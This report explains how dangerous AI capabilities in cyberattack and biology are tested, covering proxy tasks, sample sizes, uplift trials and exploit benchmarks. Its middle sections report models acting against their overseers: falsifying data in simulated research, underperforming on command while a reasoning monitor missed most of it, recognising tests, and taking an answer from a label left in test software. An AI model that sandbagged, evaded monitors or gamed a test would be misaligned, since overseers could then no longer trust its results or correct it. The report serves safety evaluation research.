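In cyber security, testers can often measure the dangerous skill itself. They copy a real program onto an isolated machine, ask the model to break into it, and check whether the model retrieved hidden text that it could reach only by breaking in. This harms nobody, and the testers can restore the machine and repeat the test. The test leaves out much of a real attack, such as defenders who notice an intruder, so testers also use cyber ranges.

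In biology, testers can't ask people to make a dangerous pathogen to learn whether a model helped them, because that would create the danger the test is meant to prevent. They instead use proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that they believe need the same skills. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model predicts how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve over a 30-day experiment. The virus poses no threat to people, but predicting its evolution requires an understanding of biology that someone designing a pathogen might also need.

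The weak point of proxy tests is the assumption that performance on them carries over to the dangerous task. OpenAI argues that its protein task is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does badly on it probably also lacks the more dangerous ability. That inference is reasonable, but a good score is harder to interpret, because a model could do well on the narrow task and still fail at open-ended design.

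Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing this assumption by describing tasks along several dimensions, calculating how similar they are, and checking whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks it was not fitted to. They suggest that a proxy should explain, at minimum, more than a quarter of the variation in the results. This would expose useless proxies, but one that just passed could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The final inference, from the proxy to the dangerous task, would also remain untested because nobody can run that task.

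OpenAI has dropped one proxy test for a different reason. Models had to design DNA sequences, and other computer models predicted how well the designs would work. A high score might therefore have meant that Astra was good at biology, or that it had learned to reproduce the scoring models' errors. OpenAI now prefers tests with unpublished results from laboratory experiments.

### What a failed attempt rules out

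A model that fails a dangerous task may still be able to do it occasionally. If it succeeds 5 per cent of the time, a tester who makes 10 independent attempts has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of seeing only failures and missing the ability.

When a model fails every attempt, testers can also calculate the highest success rate that is still plausible. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the success rate at which the model would fail every attempt only 5 per cent of the time. For 10 attempts, solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a success rate *p* of about 26 per cent.

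| Attempts, all failed | Chance of this result if the true success rate is 5% | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 30 | 21% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.3% |

Whether a 3 per cent success rate is reassuring depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker with one attempt would usually fail, but one who could try 100 times unnoticed would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that the model solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59 per cent across the set. The first figure matters more where an attacker can fail without consequence, and the average matters more where one mistake would alert the defenders.

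Detecting rare behaviour takes very large samples. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. A test with 100 runs would have missed this about 84 per cent of the time. Apollo could do 10,000 runs because they were automated, but a panel of virologists could not work through nearly that many.

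Vaccaro and colleagues want studies of harmful uplift to be designed on the basis that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. A study should be large enough to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Researchers who find no significant effect should have to show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand, rather than treat the result as proof of safety.

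These calculations account only for chance, and they hold only if attempts are independent and the attacker uses the same model, tools and instructions as the tester. A model that fails a thousand times with poor tools might still succeed with better ones.

### Weak elicitation and familiar questions

Weak elicitation is hard to detect because the result looks the same as a lack of ability. Outside testers are especially prone to it because they often get little time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. The AI Security Institute hopes to work out how much expertise and money different attackers would need to match its own results. That would help correct overestimates of the threat as well as underestimates, because a government team with privileged access may get more out of a model than most criminals could.

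A test can also overstate a model's ability if the training data included the answers. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in software that runs inside web browsers, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and used that instead.

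OpenAI responded by building a new version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. Memorization may have raised Astra's original score, but it cannot explain all of the model's ability. Fresh questions are the best remedy for contamination, though they work only until later models train on them.

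Tests can also leak their answers. In a retired biology test, the model had to pick out working proteins from groups of five without knowing how many in each group worked. OpenAI found that some early versions of the model had got the number from a label left in the test's software. A score alone would not have revealed this, so testers have to read at least some records of how the model reached its answers.

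### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It differs from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, because a model may suspect a test and still do its best. If a model did sandbag, testers could clear it for release without the safeguards it needed, and a malicious user might later use its full ability.

The AI Security Institute plans tests for three ways a model might hide something. It might misbehave so rarely that a small sample misses it. It might misbehave only once the date suggests that pre-release testing is over. Or it might look for signs of a test and underperform when it finds them.

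In Apollo's tests, Astra's output expressed suspicion of being tested in 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28 per cent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 51 per cent at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and the limited time for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. These tests measured what Astra is inclined to do. Suspicion makes such tests less reliable than tests of capability, because a model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can do so, regardless of any suspicion that it was being tested.

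OpenAI also tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, without being caught. When Astra was told to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent, which could pass for a weaker model's honest score. OpenAI then told Astra to hide its sandbagging, and had another model check its reasoning for signs of it. This monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

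That is a serious weakness in the tests, though the experiment measured what the model can do, not what it usually does. In its shorter *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also accepts that it needs ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model's system card also includes a measure that does not depend on what the model says. Investigators examine the model's internal activity, and another model judges whether awareness of a test shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that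 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit showed such an influence, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a reader cannot correct a result for an influence of unknown size. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect before, by suppressing the internal signals of test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model became more deceptive, though Anthropic considered the overall effect modest. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

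Testers are responding partly by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue them with simulated tools. A judge model then compared each simulated continuation with the original to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Realism reduces the problem but does not remove it, as Astra still voiced awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks.

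Other methods try to detect or overcome deliberate underperformance by a model. Anthropic uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the model's internal workings. The AI Security Institute is developing ways to detect deception from a model's internal activity and comparing them with methods that use only its outputs. Further training may also help, because it can reward a model for doing well on a task where it would otherwise hold back.

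How much outside testers can find out depends largely on what developers let them see. The institute had intended to monitor Astra during its cyber evaluations using summaries of the model's reasoning, but these were missing from up to 80 per cent of some long simulated cyber tests.

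## How much does AI help someone attempt harmful biology?

A model may answer questions about virology better than most virologists, but a person still has to apply those answers in a laboratory. Researchers measure how much a model helps by running uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet. The results so far depend heavily on the task. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely than those with only the internet to finish the main sequence of tasks, but on biology problems that people can solve at a computer, novices with AI were right more than three times as often.

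### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first choose participants who resemble the person in their threat model. To represent a lone attacker with little training, they usually recruit students or other volunteers with little laboratory experience. They then randomly assign each participant to use either the internet alone or the internet and one or more AI models. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might be more capable or motivated, and researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of the model.

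Both groups attempt the same proxy task, which may be a set of questions, a written plan or some harmless laboratory work. Participants know whether they have a model, because there is no placebo for one. In a careful trial, the people who score the results do not know which participants had a model. The researchers then compare the two groups' scores.

Suppose that 10 of 50 novices finish a task with the internet alone, and 15 of another 50 finish it with a model. The success rate rises from 20 to 30 per cent, an increase of 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio because it lets researchers compare tasks that are scored differently. But the ratio doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent doubles the success rate but adds only one success per hundred people.

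The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody in the internet group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign that the model makes an impossible task possible, which would call for the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, it would often be a false alarm because the result can depend on a single participant, as when one of ten people succeeds with a model and none of ten succeeds without one.

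### Trials of attack plans

The first trials tested planning, which needs no laboratory. In a RAND study published in 2024, 15 small teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64) and that the models dated from summer 2023. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

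OpenAI ran a similar trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Some participants again had only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. A forum post about the trial was soon titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

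Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran a much larger planning trial on a model that had not yet been released. The trial had 527 participants and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. Each participant received a fictional attacker's life story, a budget and a target, and wrote a plan.

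Of the biology participants, 45 planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second, another 45 never had it, and 49 had it from the start. Comparing the three groups let the researchers measure the model's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or organised crime scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

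The researchers decided beforehand that uplift would count as material only if, on at least one measure, the improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, amounted to at least 10 per cent of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In biology, experts judged that the model's instruction reached the level of an experienced teacher with a PhD in 19 per cent of the cases they rated, but the plans did not improve enough to count.

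This rule was strict. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should correct leniently for the number of comparisons, because strict corrections can hide real risks. The chemical plans show how this might happen. Access to the model improved the non-scientific parts of revised plans, but the result did not count as material uplift. Nobody carries out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

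### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could do the practical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. They all received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI.

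The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other group could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries above search results. Nobody in either group could ask another person for help.

Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They learned to measure small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured genetic material. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, which was the main test. The researchers told participants what to achieve but gave them no protocol, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed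 samples without knowing which group they came from, using criteria that left little to judgement, such as how many cells were still alive.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval where reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the whole core sequence | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
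| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| Pooled estimate for the core sequence | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main test, but with only nine successes in total, the difference means almost nothing. It had the higher success rate on four of the five separate tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where it also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. That advantage narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but reached it among those who attended at least 35 sessions (p = 0.025). The second result calls for caution because it excludes people who dropped out and is one of several such comparisons, any of which could look significant by chance.

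Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a more than doubled success rate, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85 per cent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main test.

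They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of the DNA task. The 22 comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. It still suggests that models helped people start the tasks and get further in them, even when they did not finish.

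The trial was much more rigorous than earlier ones. Hong and colleagues registered the design before the trial began and the statistical plan before they learned which participants were in which group. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Both funders commented on the design, and each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. However, Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run.

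### Larger effects at the computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reached a much more worrying conclusion in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems that need only a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

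AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a ratio of about 3.5, which is far above anything in the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success rather than the success rates.

On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, while expert virologists scored 0.222. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets with an expert score. The exception was molecular biology, where the experts scored 0.325 and the novices with AI scored 0.253. These results do not mean that the novices had become better virologists, because the experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study's design gave novices ample time.

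On one long virology task, AI gave no advantage, and the group without it scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of what a model could have added. If they are right, some of the uplift in other tasks may come from AI helping people find the right source quickly. That help would matter less to an attacker who already had the source.

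The study also has weaknesses that could have inflated the effect. Participants knew which condition they were in, and some had experience evaluating or prompting models, which most novices lack. A few found some of the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early for one set. But the effect appeared in seven of the eight sets, and these problems can't easily explain an effect that large.

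A smaller laboratory study came between these two results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Participants had to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use o1, an OpenAI model older than those in the other two studies.

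On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. The groups then differed by only one person, and staff had helped people who got stuck, so the study cannot show whether o1 made a difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues presented it as a pilot, and their observations of the volunteers were more useful than the completion counts. In an earlier version of the study, a model that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

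### Why the results differ

Hong and Zhang used much the same models, so the models' age can't explain most of the gap. Participants in both studies had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The gap must come mainly from differences in the tasks, the participants and how the researchers measured success.

Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Text is a poor way to teach it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show movements that written answers can only describe.

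Yet tacit knowledge explains less of the result than one might expect. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and the AI group did better still. Participants had far more trouble with the DNA task, which required them to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right materials. Those choices depend largely on information, and the models often got them wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. Some of the difficulty that seemed to come from a lack of hands-on skill therefore came from the models' errors, and a better model might remove it.

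Time limits also affect the result. A novice who had reached the second-to-last step when the eight weeks ended counted as a failure, the same as one who never began. A longer trial might have turned the AI group's progress into more completed tasks or let the internet group catch up, and the published data are not enough to tell which.

Novices may also fail to get the best out of a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology set, the best model scored 0.492 and novices with AI scored 0.253. The novices must have overruled correct answers, asked the wrong questions or trusted the wrong model. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although a model cannot assess how cells look without an image. But heavier use did not predict success at growing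 cells, so telling people to use the models more would probably not have been enough.

Novices also find it hard to recognise a wrong answer, so they may spend a week on a flawed suggestion that an expert could discard on reading. During the laboratory trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The laboratory trial was also easier than a real project in some ways. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified the DNA task and let people work on tasks separately. Finishing all the tasks therefore did not show that a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

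### The dispute over hands-on skill

These results support two very different conclusions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* holds that AI makes biological information easier for non-experts to get, but that their limited practical skill remains a significant barrier. On this view, scores on computer-based tests exaggerate the danger because the attacker would fail later, in the lab. The main result of the trial by Hong and colleagues fits this view well.

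The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. It also cites earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses, which suggest that people can put more of this knowledge into words than the term "tacit" implies. An assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center likewise holds that language models can already substitute for some knowledge that used to require decades of experience.

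The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn dangerous practical work alone, but it concerns chemistry, and a single success does not show how many others tried and failed. The laboratory trial offers better evidence for Brent and McKelvey's point, though the trial's paper does not present it that way. A lack of practical skill stopped most of the novices, but five people with almost no experience finished the core sequence in eight weeks without a teacher or AI.

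Critics also say that the trials are too small to rule out serious uplift, which depends on what counts as serious. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 440 people in each group to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, but only about 45 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fivefold rise, the size of effect that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a safety concern. The trial was therefore far too small to exclude a doubling but large enough to make a fivefold increase unlikely.

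The published counts also allow a rough comparison with Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk, which assumed that AI would enable another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two groups is about 7 percentage points, which is evidence against a 10-point effect for mid-2025 models and users like these. The effect could still be that large for people with more time, more skill at prompting or a newer model.

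Newer models are the main reason for caution about the trial's reassuring result. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, and mention biology-specific systems that make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, the task where their participants most needed help. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its model Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. This is a developer's description of its own model, and it isn't direct evidence of how much the model would help novices in a laboratory. But nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models from 2026, so the reassuring evidence is about a year older than the models people now use.

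Developers have sometimes acted without waiting for laboratory evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

Repeating the laboratory trial with a 2026 model could settle part of the dispute. Novices should still fail at about the same rate if practical skill is the lasting barrier, but many more should complete the DNA task if the earlier models' mistakes were holding them back.

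### Proposals for better trials

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials in biology and other fields. They identified nine recurring problems, several of which affected the biology trials. One is that the AI being tested keeps changing. GPT-5 came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, and participants could use it from then on. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection. In both studies, people in the same group had different help depending on when they did the work. Trials could avoid this by using a frozen copy of a model, though the copy may be out of date by the time the results appear.

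The comparison group is also becoming less realistic, because fewer people use the internet without AI as it spreads into search engines and office software. Even in the closely controlled laboratory trial, four people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI to study. Paskov and colleagues recommend shared conventions for what a control group may use, and a common library of tasks so that researchers can compare trials. They also suggest bringing participants to a similar level of skill with AI. That would make the effect easier to measure, but it would also make participants less like an untrained attacker and more like a well-prepared one, so the right amount of training depends on the threat model.

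Much of what researchers have learned never becomes public. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews, three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Only one of the people they interviewed worked at an AI company. Paskov and colleagues propose agreed rules for handling sensitive information, so that researchers could share at least their methods. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, also from 2026, gives 33 guidelines for designing and reporting such trials, drawing on medicine, economics and other fields that have used them for longer.

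Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third group in which the model does the task alone. If people with a model do no better than the model by itself, they contribute little and the uplift comes from passing on its answers. If they do worse, as in much of the study by Zhang and colleagues, the measured uplift understates what a more skilful user could achieve. This comparison works for questions and plans, but testing the model alone on laboratory work would require a robot.

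Vaccaro and colleagues ask for statistical certainty, but Romero-Severson and colleagues think this is unrealistic because people vary so much and the outcomes are so hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how a model helps or misleads them. The red button, for example, suggested that instructions for using equipment might be a point where developers could limit misuse. But such observations cannot show whether a model doubles an attacker's chances or leaves them unchanged, which developers need to know when they decide on safeguards. A large trial can collect both kinds of evidence, as the one by Hong and colleagues did.

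Laboratory trials also take months, and by the time one ends there may be a new model. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts at its discussions repeatedly described testing as lagging behind the models. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running one or more very large trials to find out exactly where AI helps, then turning those moments into automated tests for later models. For example, a test might show a model a video of a novice making a common mistake and check whether the model notices.

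Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical forecast instead. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how a model's scores on ordinary tests relate to the uplift it gives people, then predict a new model's uplift from its scores. They would save human trials for spot checks and for models with a worrying forecast. This is attractive because test scores are easy to collect. But there are only a handful of comparable trials, and the laboratory trial found little benefit from models that already scored very well. A forecast based on so little data could be badly wrong about the next model.

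### Experts, agents and design models

Most trials test novices, partly because novices are easier to find. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in a nearby field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than basic competence. OpenAI's 2024 trial included 50 biologists with PhDs, but it tested written answers and a model that is now long out of date. Experts might finish a laboratory task with or without AI, so researchers running a laboratory trial with them would have to compare how long they took or how many of their experiments failed.

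AI agents could also change the results for novices. Participants in the laboratory trial asked a chatbot questions and had to decide what to do with each answer. An agent can search databases, run biological software and check its own work, so its user needs less skill at asking questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents of this kind. Zhang and colleagues used part of it, and novices scored 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without it on one coding task about DNA fragments. A team at RAND has been studying whether agents lower the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not hold for models with more tools, such as systems that automate laboratory work. Such systems would also directly test the argument about hands-on skill, because a machine would do some of the work that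 novices find hard.

Biological design models learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text, and they propose new ones. The Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. General models are starting to do similar work. Axios reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, a common early step in developing a drug.

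Both results relied on specialists and a well-equipped laboratory, so they do not show how much the models added to what those specialists could have done anyway, or whether a less skilled person could have used the designs. A trial could ask biologists to improve a harmless protein, and compare those who have a design model with those who have only conventional software. The published uplift trials have instead measured help with work that experts already know how to do, whereas a design model might help an expert make something that nobody has made before.

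## How is cyberattack capability tested, and what have the tests found?

The main difficulty in testing cyberattack capability is that models keep improving until the tests are too easy for them. Since 2023, testers have moved from questions to small puzzles, then to flaws in real software and whole simulated networks. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network it had built, the first time it used that network as a test. No security staff were defending the network, so the result does not show that the models could break into a well-run company's network.

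### Questions and puzzles

The simplest tests measure what a model knows. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, WMDP, as mainly a multiple-choice proxy for hazardous knowledge. A model could do well on it and still be unable to break into a computer system. The AI Security Institute also started by probing models through chat before it turned to practical tasks.

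The first practical tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that security professionals use for training and competitions. The model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag, which a computer can check. The AI Security Institute has challenges at four levels of difficulty, and no model could complete one at expert level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of its attempts at that level, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

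Each puzzle tests a single skill, whereas an intruder has to combine many. In an April 2025 contest, AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easiest challenges, about as well as the 403 human teams, but people far outperformed them on the final, multi-step challenges. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports these figures from the organiser, Hack The Box, which was launching a product for testing AI agents.

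### From finding a flaw to using it

Testers also moved from puzzles to ordinary software. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, organisers planted 70 flaws in software and asked teams to build AI systems that could find and repair them. The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws (77 per cent, up from 37 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier) and repaired 43, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. Organisers know the right answers when they plant the flaws themselves, but planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes programmers make.

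Other tests use real flaws that maintainers have since repaired. Their designers have to decide what counts as success, because noticing a flaw is a long way from using it. Saebo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of output:

- **Security analysis** explains what the flaw is and where it lies.
- **A proof of concept** triggers the flaw, for instance by making the program crash.
- **An exploit** uses the flaw to do something unauthorised, such as running the attacker's own commands.

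CyberGym tests models on 1,507 past software flaws and requires only a proof of concept. A model succeeds if it crashes the flawed version of a program without also crashing the repaired one. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached the maximum score on this test.

How much a proof of concept helps an attacker depends on what it does. Saebo and colleagues had security experts grade proofs of concept by how much work remained to turn each into an attack, and asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. When the proof of concept already amounted to an attack, it raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks and the other's from 21 to 26. When it gave an attacker strong control but left work to do, successes rose from 14 to 17 out of 24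 for one model and from 11 to 18 for the other. At the lowest grade, where the proof of concept only showed that the flaw was reachable, neither model wrote a working exploit for any of the nine tasks added for the experiment. A test that counts crashes therefore gives the same score to outputs of very different value to an attacker.

### Why Anthropic searched for unknown flaws

Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public benchmark was hard enough to show how well the model could write exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company instead had the model search for zero-days and then build exploits for them. This kind of test has no maximum score and reduces the problem of memorised answers.

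The drawback is that there is no answer key, so someone has to confirm that each reported flaw is real. A working exploit is the most direct check, because an imaginary flaw cannot give an attacker control of a program. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised relatively few false alarms partly because it is skilled at writing exploits. The software's maintainers provide a second, independent check. The model reported five flaws in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. One was real but of low severity, and the other four were false alarms.

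Zero-day searches are also a poor way to compare models. Maintainers fix the flaws one model finds, so the next model searches different software, and the number of discoveries depends on how much the tester spends. Two harder benchmarks appeared within about a month of the announcement and allowed a more exact comparison with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests AI models on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the repair, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. Its score depends on which of 16 abilities it demonstrates, from triggering the flaw to running code of its own choice. A program checks each ability by comparing the flawed version with the repaired one or by rerunning the exploit under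 changed conditions, so that a lucky guess doesn't count. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the researchers verified the results from the transcripts.

Mythos Preview ran its own code through 21 of the 41 flaws. Opus 4.6 made some progress towards an exploit but never ran its own code, and neither did any other model in the same test setup. One model, using proprietary tools, ran its own code through two flaws.

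ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and many other programs. With two hours per task and extra security protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if exploits of other flaws in the same programs count. Its developers told Epoch AI that probably only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow this kind of attack, so a perfect score would be around 580.

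A tenfold increase can come from a smaller improvement in the model's underlying skill, because exploits take several steps and a model that fails at the last one gets no credit on ExploitGym. If an exploit has five independent steps, raising the success rate at each from 50 to 85 per cent raises the success rate for the whole exploit from 3 to 44 per cent. Steady improvement can therefore look sudden. The practical change is sudden too, because an attacker can do much more with a finished exploit than with a nearly finished one.

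### How large was the jump?

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about writing exploits and finding flaws.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The exact lead is uncertain because the intervals overlap and the index depends on which benchmarks are included. But all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the whole jump, because Epoch AI counted partial progress on ExploitBench and on simulated networks.

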